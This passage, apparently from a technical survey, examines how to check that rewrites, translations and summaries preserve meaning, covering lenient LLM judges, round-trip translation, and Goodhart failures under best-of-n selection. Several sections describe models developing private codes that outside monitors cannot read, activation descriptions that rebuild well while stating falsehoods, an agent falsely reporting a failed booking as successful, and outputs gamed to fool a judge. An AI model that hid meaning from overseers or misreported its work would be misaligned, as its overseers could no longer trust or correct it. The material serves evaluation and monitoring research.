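The rewrites may also contain changes that Kaliutau did not plan. A review of 24 rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning in 20. These possible shifts don't make approval any more justified, but they weaken the explanation that rewording alone hid the planted edit. A judge with the checklist may also have rejected a text because of one of these shifts rather than the planted edit. In one rewrite, the sentence after the one containing "always" gave an explicit exception to it, so approval was easier to defend.

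Gemma wrote all the rewrites and approved more altered passages than any other judge. Bias toward its own prose cannot fully explain this, because Gemma also approved the most bare edits, and DeepSeek approved nearly as many rewrites without having written any. The audit used only one rewriter and one family of prompts, and a single annotator selected the edits. The passages were a deliberate challenge set, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary editing causes such errors.

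### How the instructions set the standard

Published judge prompts differ at least as much as Kaliutau's two. The one in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instructs the judge to ignore expressions of uncertainty. In one of its examples, the question is whom Hillary Clinton married, and "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" counts as equivalent to "Bill Clinton". This is reasonable for comparing answers separately from how confidently they are expressed. But anyone who reused the prompt to check medical summaries would be instructing the judge to ignore any "may" that a summary had dropped.

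The prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) is far stricter, but its examples set two different standards. The prompt counts adding or removing critical information as a change of meaning, and one example rejects "She bought a car yesterday" as a version of "She bought a red car yesterday." But the first example accepts "A cat is lying on a mat" in place of "The cat is sleeping on the mat", although a cat can lie on a mat awake.

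A graded scale can be more lenient than its high scores suggest. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), which compares short answers, an answer with "a meaningful omission or addition" can still score 0.80 to 0.94, so approving everything above 0.8 means accepting meaningful omissions.

A scale in *MindCopilot* (2026) gives 5 or 6 out of 10 to overlapping sentences that differ significantly in quantity, scope or polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negative). It gives 0 or 1 to direct contradictions. Changing "may delete" to "may not delete" fits both descriptions. *AutoMetrics* (2025) reproduces a scale that gives simplified sentences a single mark for simplicity, fluency and meaning combined. A sentence scores 75 out of 100 if it is somewhat simpler, mostly fluent and "close" in meaning.

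Small prompt changes can alter verdicts without much effect on overall accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how well 60 judge designs could tell whether answers to questions were accurate. Their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, but replacing the basic prompt with the longest one cut what the researchers call the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. On ambiguous items, designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

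In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that applied a written safety policy to records of AI agents' actions. They made some policy changes that were meant to change the standard and others that changed only the wording. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one reversed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe, as intended.

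Rewording the policy reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judges' normal variation between runs, even though three people certified that the rewordings kept its force, scope and exceptions. For three of the four main models, the most disruptive rewording only moved the exceptions to a section at the front. By these figures, the deliberate change had a much larger effect than the rewording, although Weng and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable in strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, showed no excess reversals when the policy was reworded.

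Telling a judge to be strict does not reliably help. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on grading solutions, an instruction to be strict cut one judge's accuracy by 11.9% because it began to reject correct work, and an instruction to be lenient cut another's by 10.2%. The best judges barely changed. Kaliutau's checklist instead told the judge which differences count, which is more definite than a general instruction to be strict.

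### Fluent accounts of failed work

A rubric can also direct the judge to evidence that smooth prose might hide. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) studied this in records of AI agents' work, not in transformed texts. In one record, an airline's booking system returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. A judge with a general-purpose rubric passed the agent's work.

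The RubricForge method collects cases where the judge's verdict differed from the known outcome. It has a language model revise the rubric using these cases, then tests the revised rubric on a separate set of tasks. One revised rubric included checks for errors from tools and for whether the agent had fulfilled the request.

The judge passed nine of 52 failed customer-service tasks with the general rubric and six with the revised one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half as many, and a difference of three tasks could easily be chance (p = 0.248). With each rubric, the judge also rejected eight of the ten successful tasks. On a shopping benchmark, it passed 23 of 47 failed tasks with the general rubric and 22 with the revised one.

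The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The evidence that a judge can accept a confident account of failed work is clearer than the evidence that the revised rubric prevents this.

### Agreement with people

Judges can still do well on a narrow question. Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two sentences stated its main finding with more certainty. They did not tell it which sentence was the original, had it assess the certainty of each before comparing them, and ran every pair twice with the order reversed. They counted opposite verdicts as a tie.

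On 240 pairs, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for the average individual annotator against the rest of the group. The judge therefore predicted the group's view better than a typical annotator did. But the annotators agreed little with each other, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Belem and colleagues validated the judge only for pairs that express the same underlying claim, and they say other uses need separate tests.

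Korobeynikova and colleagues asked for an overall mark for meaning. Three experts rated 360 simplified German sentences and agreed well with one another (0.78 on a similar scale). The average mark from three small judge models correlated with the experts' average at 0.77. But for one group of sentences, the experts gave total scores below 20 while the judges gave 40 to 100. Judges' scores can therefore correlate highly with experts' scores across a whole set even if the judges' false approvals are concentrated among the worst texts.

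An agreement rate can look even higher when almost every item in the test has kept its meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typing errors to test questions, deleted minor words, and split or merged words. It counted the meaning as preserved if a question could still be answered reliably and had the same correct answer. GPT-5 agreed with human experts in 94% of cases.

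But GPT-5 flagged a loss in only five of 2,400 questions, so a judge that approved everything would have given the same verdict on the other 2,395. Most of GPT-5's disagreements with the experts were therefore probably over losses that the experts flagged and GPT-5 did not.

Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate paraphrases that GPT-4o itself had written. Its rating exactly matched the rounded human average 83.3% of the time, but the rank correlation was only 0.447. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, which makes exact agreement easy and ranking difficult. The researchers added some deliberately poor paraphrases, but these made up only about 5% of the sample.

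People set different standards too. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims kept their meaning. One reported a change in 4.7% of judgments and another in 32.7%, although some of that gap may be because they judged different claims. People can also be more lenient than models. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), human annotators scored a set of rewrites higher than the model judge did on the main measure.

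Chen and colleagues argue that agreement with human labels cannot show that a judge measures the right thing. Across five public sets of labels, predictors using only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. A judge could therefore match many of them by responding to features such as length.

They propose reporting two rates instead. *Invariance* is how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and *sensitivity* is how often it changes after an edit that should matter. A judge that approves everything has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, so the evaluator needs both rates.

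Chen and colleagues measured invariance and sensitivity for seven judges in four subject areas, using scientific claims and edits whose effect human annotators had confirmed. To compare the judges fairly, they asked the judges for graded scores and set the cut-offs themselves. With invariance at 0.945, sensitivity was only 0.319, so about two thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict did not. Judges caught edits that widened a claim's scope 12 percentage points more often than edits that stated the claim more firmly.

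### Whether a second measure adds anything

Since a judge can miss so much, it seems sensible to check its verdicts with another measure. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) considers which one to use. The software of that name makes small changes to text that should preserve its meaning. Tran had a Llama model judge 313 pairs of original and altered texts, and the cosine between the texts' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts. Tran concludes that the cosine would merely track the judge and "confirm nothing".

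Tran instead used edit distance, which measures how many characters have changed. Its correlation with the judge was −0.37. A substantial edit distance shows that the judge was not just approving near-identical texts, but it doesn't show that the meaning survived. The judge returned "same" for one altered version of "What is the capital of France" even though it began "Why did the capital of France". The test used only six starting texts.

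Correlation alone is an imperfect guide to whether two measures of meaning are independent, because two accurate measures would also correlate. The evaluator needs to know whether they make errors on the same texts. Suppose 20 of 100 texts whose meaning has changed pass each measure, and the evaluator accepts a text only if it passes both. About four of the changed texts will be accepted if the errors are unrelated, but all 20 will be if both measures fail on the same texts. The evaluator can find out which case is closer to the truth only by testing both measures on texts with known changes.

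Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on records of AI agents operating computers and found that the most common error in every model family was accepting an unfinished task as complete. This mistake accounted for two thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors.

A second judge also helps less when both have high error rates. In Kaliutau's audit, Gemma approved 61 of the 80 altered rewrites and DeepSeek approved 60, so at least 41 must have been approved by both. Requiring both to approve would still have let those through.

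## Rebuilding the original from the transformed text

An evaluator can also check a transformed text by asking someone who has never seen the source to reconstruct it from the transformed text. If they succeed, the transformed text must have contained what they needed. The evaluator then compares the reconstruction with the source, usually using a similarity score or a model judge, so this check has the same weaknesses as those measures.

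The method suits translation and paraphrase, which should keep everything, but is poorly suited to summaries, because nobody can rebuild the details a summary rightly leaves out. A low score doesn't show whether the missing part was an aside or an exception. The rebuilder can also raise the score by guessing. A language model trained on many rules for email assistants might expand "The assistant deletes messages more than 30 days old" by adding "once the user has confirmed". If the source contained that condition, the score would count it as preserved even though the transformed text had lost it. A no-text baseline, in which the rebuilder tries to write the source from its topic alone, helps here too.

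### Translating there and back

In *round-trip translation*, a system translates an English sentence into another language, and the same system or a different one translates the result back into English. The usual method then compares the two English sentences directly, whereas AskQE, which also translates back, compares answers to questions. Nobody needs to read the other language or supply a human translation. *M-GATE* (2026) uses round-trip translation to test models on 100 sentences in each of 29 languages. It requests the translation back into English separately and without any context, so the model can't simply repeat the original.

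The evaluator usually wants to assess the transformation, but the score also depends on the reconstruction. Suppose a system translates the email rule into German, where *darf löschen* means "may delete" and *muss löschen* means "must delete".

| German text | Backward step | Rebuilt English | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *darf löschen* | correct | "may delete" | A good translation passes |
| *muss löschen* | correct | "must delete" | A bad translation fails |
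| *darf löschen* | wrong | "must delete" | A good translation fails |
| *muss löschen* | wrong | "may delete" | A bad translation passes |

*SemMT* (2020) points out that when the rebuilt sentence is wrong, the evaluator can't tell which step caused the error. Even two faultless steps can produce a mismatch. As *SemMT* notes, Chinese and Japanese nouns have the same form in the singular and the plural, so "a message" might come back as "messages". Averages don't show which step lost details either. If each step independently keeps 90% of the details, 81% survive the round trip, but the result is the same if the forward step keeps 81% and the backward step keeps everything.

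The last row of the table is a false approval. It requires two errors that cancel out, which can happen when the translator and back-translator share a misunderstanding. English speakers learning German often translate "must not delete" as *muss nicht löschen*, which means "does not have to delete". A back-translator who made the same mistake would restore "must not delete", so the round trip would not reveal the error, even though a German reader would think that deletion was optional.

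### Why copying raised the score

Copying can let a bad translation pass a round-trip check, even when nothing has been misunderstood. Older statistical translation systems left unknown words in the original language. An English word left in a German translation doesn't help a German reader, but it survives the return trip intact. In an example from *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022), one system left "reclassified" and "Biotech" untranslated. A better system wrote *Biotechnologie*, which came back as "Biotechnology" and lost marks for not matching "Biotech", so the worse translation had the higher round-trip score.

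Zhuo and colleagues argue that copying explains why earlier studies found that round-trip scores were a poor guide to forward quality. They built statistical systems for six translation directions, with and without copying, and correlated the round-trip scores with scores for the forward translations. With copying, the linear correlations were between −0.90 and −1.00, so worse systems tended to get higher round-trip scores. Without it, they were 0.99 or 1.00. The rank correlations changed less. They were between −0.40 and 0.20 with copying and between 0.20 and 1.00 without it, which suggests that a few extreme systems account for much of the change in the linear correlations.

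Neural systems copy about half as many words, and most of those are names that should stay the same. For these systems, Zhuo and colleagues predicted forward scores from round-trip scores across 33 languages, with correlations of 0.80 or more in their main test. But the forward scores were automatic comparisons with a human translation. Round-trip scores predicted people's ratings of individual sentences less well, with correlations of only 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. An existing quality model that used no round trip reached 0.47 and 0.64. A round trip is therefore more useful for ranking systems over many sentences than for deciding whether one translation is safe to use.

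As a precaution, *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) discards any round trip if a language-identification program finds that the intermediate text is not in the intended language. Even with this filter, the paper warns that a low score probably indicates a poor translation, but a high score may have a cause other than a good translation.

Another precaution is to use several back-translators. Zhuo and colleagues simulated a competition in which three to five ordinary systems faced two that relied on copying. When each system translated its own output back, the scores correlated with forward quality at −0.30 to −0.40. When every output went through all the competitors' back-translators and the researchers averaged the results, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.98, and the method identified both copying systems every time. *Revisiting Round-trip Translation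 for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) reports that the choice of back-translator matters less if the final comparison uses meaning instead of exact words. Such a comparison should also treat "Biotech" and "Biotechnology" as equivalent.

### Round trips with current models

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested three open models, each with and without extended reasoning, and ranked these six variants by how many passages survived a round trip. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. A popular multilingual mathematics test had a correlation of −0.09 with the same ratings.

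With only six models, 0.94 means that the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. That is good agreement, but users vote for many reasons besides faithful translation.

Skorobogat and colleagues also built a harder test that translates 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages and then back into English. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97.0% of the time on the chains of well-resourced languages and 59.2% on the African and South American chains, where the next best model passed 32.0% of the time. A model judge deducted one point for a minor error, five for an error that altered the meaning and 25 for a critical error, and the pass mark was 80. If the deductions start from 100, a text with four errors that alter its meaning still passes.

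They acknowledge that a correct round trip does not guarantee a correct intermediate translation, since awkward or overly formal wording can disappear on the way back. To test how much this matters, they used sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and abrupt changes of register, and found that the models ranked in much the same order as before. But this compares one set of round-trip scores with another, so it can't show that the intermediate translations were right.

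### The relabelling argument

Copying and matching mistakes are examples of a more general problem, which would remain even if the final comparison were perfect. Call the system that produces the transformed text the writer, W, and the system that restores the source the rebuilder, R. Let σ be an operation that swaps "may" and "must" throughout a text, so that applying it twice restores the original.

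1. Begin with a pair that works. From the email rule, W writes "Provided the user agrees, the assistant may remove emails older than 30 days unless a client sent them", and R rebuilds the rule exactly.
2. Change the writer so that it swaps the two words before passing on its text: W′(S) = σ(W(S)). The text now states that the assistant *must* remove the emails.
3. Change the rebuilder so that it swaps the words before it starts work: R′(T) = R(σ(T)).
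4. The swaps cancel: R′(W′(S)) = R(σ(σ(W(S)))) = R(W(S)).

The rebuilt text is the same as before for every possible source, so any score that compares it with the source is also the same, whether the score comes from counting shared words or from a panel of lawyers. But anyone else who reads the transformed text will think the assistant has a duty to delete the emails.

The argument applies to any consistent change that the rebuilder can undo, such as swapping "30" and "90" or writing the whole text in cipher. It also applies to an imperfect pair, which makes the same mistakes before and after the change. So a recovery score, however high, shows at most that the information is available to a rebuilder that can decode it, not what the words convey to other readers.

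*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) proves, for texts that describe a language model's internal state, that every reconstruction score stays the same when writer and rebuilder adopt a consistent relabelling. It also proves that what an outside reader can learn depends on how well that reader's interpretation agrees with the writer's convention. The reconstruction score contains no information about this agreement, so it cannot show what the reader will learn. The reasoning doesn't depend on what is being rebuilt, so it also applies to ordinary source texts.

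The third step needs the most scrutiny because it happens only if the rebuilder shares the writer's convention. An independent rebuilder that takes English words in their ordinary sense would restore "must", and comparison with the source would then reveal the change. The risk is greater when one model both writes and rebuilds the text, or when the two models have trained together. Using other systems' back-translators therefore helps, although it can't catch a mistake that all of them share.

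### The translation game

The argument proves that a private code is possible, but not that models would develop one. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, observed models doing so. They had one model translate French image captions into English and a second translate that English into German. They first trained the models separately, so the English started out ordinary, then trained them together and rewarded them only for the German. The second model produced German instead of rebuilding the French, but the incentive was the same, because the English only had to be useful to that model.

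On BLEU's scale of 0 to 100, the German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One pair of models used "punk" to mean "child". The word appeared in the English for 15 of the 35 captions whose human translation contained "child". For a caption about a child sitting on a rock, the English was "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", yet the German was correct. Nothing in the training data linked "punk" with children, so this meaning must have arisen during the models' joint training.

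Most of the improvement didn't require a private code. When Lee and colleagues froze the first model so that its English couldn't change, the German score still reached 22.37, achieving about three quarters of the gain. Adding a reward for fluent English raised both languages' scores, but fluent sentences could still lose content. One described an old man "in a jacket" when the caption said the jacket was black. With a further reward for English that matched the picture, the German score reached about 28 and the English score recovered to between 23.65 and 26.24, depending on which texts the researchers used to define fluency.

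Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the game with a different training method. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.32 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. They then tried *seeded iterated learning*, which alternates between improving the models and having a fresh copy learn from the result:

1. Copy the current pair of models. The copies are the teachers and the originals are the students.
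2. Train the teachers together for a limited time to produce better German.
3. Have the French-to-English teacher translate many captions into English.
4. Train the French-to-English student to imitate those translations, also for a limited time, and then let the English-to-German student adjust to the new English.
5. Start again with the students as the current pair.

The idea is that a student with limited time to learn picks up regular patterns more easily than odd ones. Useful improvements should therefore pass to the next round, while private usages such as "punk" tend to drop out. The German score rose by 12.6 points, slightly more than with ordinary training, and the English score stayed at its original level. But the procedure held back the drift without removing the incentive for it. When the researchers returned to ordinary joint training, the English score began to fall sharply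 while the German score continued to improve.

*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), by the same group, reports another weakness of the method. Models trained this way assigned lower probability to human-written English than models whose training kept returning to human translations. But the English of those other models stayed good for a long time and then suddenly collapsed. Training the teachers on the human translations avoided the collapse and gave the best English score of the methods tested.

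The models were small, so the size of the drift is a poor guide to current systems. The experiments are still useful because the captions had human English translations, so the researchers could see the private code forming. The German scores alone would have shown only steady progress.

Joint training doesn't always make the middle text worse. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had a single model translate English into another language and back, and rewarded it when the rebuilt English shared many characters and words with the original. They tested two model sizes on six languages, most of them with little training data. Forward translations improved in all twelve cases, by 0.5 to 5.1 points on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. The training also penalised the model for moving far from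 its starting point, which probably discouraged it from inventing a private code. Forward quality collapsed when they replaced the overlap reward with a learned similarity metric.

### When the original is a model's internal state

A *natural language autoencoder* applies the same idea to an original that is not a text. While a language model processes a passage, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Researchers want to know what information these numbers contain, partly because a model may represent information that never appears in its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models at Anthropic for this purpose. One, the verbaliser, writes a short English description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild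 the activation from the description alone.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the average squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A share of 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

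This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To encourage readable descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a "warm start", in which they had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many snippets of text and trained both models to connect these summaries with the activations for the same snippets. This usually explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Joint training, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point, then raised the share to between 0.6 and 0.8.

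The descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved. The researchers ran five tests in which they had good reason to know what an activation contained, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same period, the writing got worse and the rate of false claims about the passage stayed roughly flat.

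The false claims were often close to the truth. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In the Opus 4.6 version, a model judge rated 64% of claims about a passage's theme as true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Deleting a true claim generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

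### Testing for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. If the two models had been relying on exact wording or word order, reconstruction should have become much worse. It became only slightly worse, and the gap between the original and altered descriptions did not grow during training.

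This is good evidence against codes that depend on phrasing. It is weaker evidence against relabelling, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the ordinary meaning of each word, even where the pair uses the word in a private sense. If a description used "must" where the pair meant "may", the paraphrase would use "must" or "has to", and a reconstructor that had learned to reverse the meaning could still recover "may".

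Another experiment tests relabelling more directly. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a note that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions of its activation so that even numbers earned a penalty instead. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and shifted the model's own activation in the direction of the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random shift. If the pair had swapped the meanings of "reward" and "penalty", the edit should not have had this effect. The experiment covers only two words in an artificial setting, but a pair that had relabelled words would fail this kind of test, which changes a word and checks whether the rebuilt original changes in the right direction.

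### False descriptions that rebuild well

A later experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, shows that false descriptions can still score well on reconstruction. It changed only the warm start, training the verbaliser and reconstructor on deliberately false statements that Claude wrote about each snippet. After joint training, this version explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 after a normal warm start, but a model judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible, which roughly means untrue of the passage.

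The normal version's descriptions weren't very truthful either. Their share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training, even as reconstruction improved. The descriptions from Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 contained many more true claims, but that version explained less of the variance, about 0.61. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but it doesn't suggest that the version that explains more variance has more truthful descriptions.

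There are two likely explanations for why false descriptions can work so well. First, they contained a few accurate words. Even in descriptions meant to be false, Claude usually quoted the end of the snippet correctly, and a version trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 0.67 of the variance. Second, the false claims may have varied with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode, which would be a natural case of relabelling. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

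Joint training did remove words that carried no information. In another version, every warm-start description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser copied this sentence at first, but it disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same every time, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the passage can help the reconstructor, and then nothing in the training removes it. The experiment used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's run on the same model, so the exact rates may not hold for larger models.

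### What outside readers can learn

Denamganaï tested directly whether a reader can use these descriptions to tell a true account from a false one. The tests used about 95 real conversations for each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by altering one or two claims, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". Various automated readers had to rank the true account above the false ones. Denamganaï calculates each reader's gain like the retained share for later tasks, except that the ceiling is a perfect score and the baseline uses evidence from the wrong conversation instead of no text. This baseline shows how well a reader can do just by noticing which account sounds true.

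The readers did fairly well when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They did much worse when the alternatives were close rivals. A model judge that read the description gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same judge gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself, so the questions were easy to answer from the conversation.

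The poor results could have come from a private code that an outside judge wouldn't know. To test this, Denamganaï also had the reconstructors convert the description and each candidate account into activations, then checked which account came closest to the description. The reconstructor trained with the verbaliser should be able to decode any code they shared, but it gained only about 18% for Qwen and at most 28% for Gemma. For Qwen, a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbaliser did no worse, though with so few conversations the test could have missed a modest difference. For Gemma, the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser did do better than the one that wasn't, which suggests that the pair had developed some private conventions. But even the reconstructors trained with the verbalisers failed to separate most true accounts from false ones, so private conventions can't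 be the main reason for the poor results.

The reconstructors did even worse when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account, and their gains were no longer significantly above zero. They had evidently been relying partly on the account's wording, much as similarity scores do.

Denamganaï attributes the failure to the training objective, which compares each rebuilt activation with a single target and never requires the description to rule out a similar but false alternative. The same problem can arise with ordinary texts. For example, a summary of the email rule might let someone pick that rule out of a thousand others without telling them whether clients' messages are exempt.

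When a conversation settles a fact, a monitor can read the conversation. Descriptions of activations would be more valuable for facts that don't appear in the text, so Denamganaï also tested one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint supplied the correct label. A simple linear classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers who relied on them recovered little of this information.

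## Why a sound measure fails once outputs are chosen for their scores

A measure's scores can match careful readers' judgements on thousands of ordinary outputs and still lead to the wrong choice when outputs are selected by score. The simplest form of selection is *best-of-n*, which means generating n drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. Because that draft was chosen for its score, it isn't typical of ordinary outputs, and it may have come first because of an error in the measure.

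### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy can part from its target under pressure.

*Regressional* failure happens because selecting for any imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Suppose a model judge is sometimes a little too lenient, at random. The highest-scoring of fifty summaries is probably good, but the judge probably also treated it leniently, so its score overstates its quality.

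In *extremal* failure, selection pushes texts into a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary simplifications, versions with shorter sentences may be easier to read and just as accurate. But a system that keeps shortening its sentences will eventually have to drop "except those from clients". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The evaluator's rule may have been an approximation that worked only in the middle of the range, or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary.

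*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the measure, or something that feeds into it, without affecting the target. Careful summarisers might both copy numbers correctly and keep the source's conditions, so the share of correct numbers would predict overall faithfulness. If a developer then instructs a summariser to copy every number, the share rises, but the summariser keeps conditions no more often than before.

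*Adversarial* failure involves a second party with its own aims. For example, a translation agency that is paid for each approved text might learn that the model judge gives higher scores to translations with a note saying that all conditions have been kept, and add the note to every translation. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

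The first two mechanisms need only selection, and two small models show how differently they behave.

### When the error is random

In the first model, each draft has a true value G and a score M, and the score is the true value plus an error E:

M = G + E

G and E are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A high score is then equally likely to reflect a good draft or a lucky error, so a draft's expected true value is half its score. The general formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, is

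expected G = M × Var(G) ÷ (Var(G) + Var(E))

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the true value and the error add up to 2, so the top score among 100 drafts averages about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. The true value of that draft averages half as much, about 1.77, because true value accounts for half the variance in scores.

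| Drafts | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score overstates the gain by a factor of two throughout, but more selection still produces better drafts. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind of failure to correct for, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust the score down to match.

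The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all drafts and only 0.30 among the top 1%. A weak correlation among the highest-scoring drafts is therefore not enough to show that selection is harmful.

### One bad draft in 200

In the second model, the error is a blind spot. A summariser working on the email rule nearly always keeps the exception for clients, which is awkward to fit in, but leaves it out of one draft in 200. The measure takes no account of the exception and rewards the smoother sentence, so a draft without it outscores every honest draft. If the batch contains even one such draft, that draft (or another like it) wins. The chance of this is

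1 − 0.995ⁿ

| Drafts | Chance that the winner lacks the exception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

With 139 or more drafts, the highest-scoring draft is more likely than not to be bad. Unlike in the first model, choosing from more drafts makes the result worse, and discounting the scores doesn't help because the bad drafts would still rank highest.

Validation on ordinary output would probably miss this. Suppose the bad drafts, those without the exception, are truly the worst and the measure ranks all the others perfectly. The rank correlation between score and true value is then 0.97, an impressive validation result. A sample of 100 ordinary drafts has a 61% chance of containing no bad drafts, and an evaluator would need 598 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The evaluator would learn much more from a few of the winners, since 92% of them are bad when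 n is 500.

The model keeps the share of bad drafts fixed at one in 200, as best-of-n does. Training on the score would raise that share, because each bad draft that scores highest makes the system more likely to write another.

### The tails of the error

The two models differ in how the measure's largest errors arise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the general case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They start from the same equation, M = G + E, and ask what happens as selection keeps a smaller and smaller share of top scorers. They call the failure *weak* if further selection becomes useless and *strong* if it becomes harmful.

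The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution but only uncommon under a power law, as very large cities and fortunes are.

| True value | Error | As selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | True value keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
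| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to the average for unselected outputs |

In the last case, an extremely high score almost always comes from one huge error. Good and bad texts can both have such errors, so the score no longer gives the evaluator any information about the text. If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. The measure remains excellent if very good texts are more common than very large errors, but if large errors are much more common, it can become negatively correlated with the true value among the top scorers.

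El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and truth is 0.9, an evaluator should keep no fewer than about half of the candidates. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of meaning correlate with human judgment at even 0.9. The rule would be too strict for a measure with normally distributed errors, but an evaluator seldom knows how thick the tail is. Most scores have a maximum, so the results for unlimited errors don't strictly apply to them. For a score out of 100, the practical issue is whether the texts that score 99 are good.

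These results assume that the error is unrelated to the true value. That assumption is false in the model with the missing exception, where only bad drafts get the large bonus. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the tail of the error is thickest for the worst outputs, the expected true value can fall without limit as selection tightens, even though the average error is zero at every level of quality. In their simulation of a recommendation algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

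A link between error and truth isn't enough to hide a failure, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the two depend on each other while keeping both normal. If a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the true value changes with the selection threshold in proportion to

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

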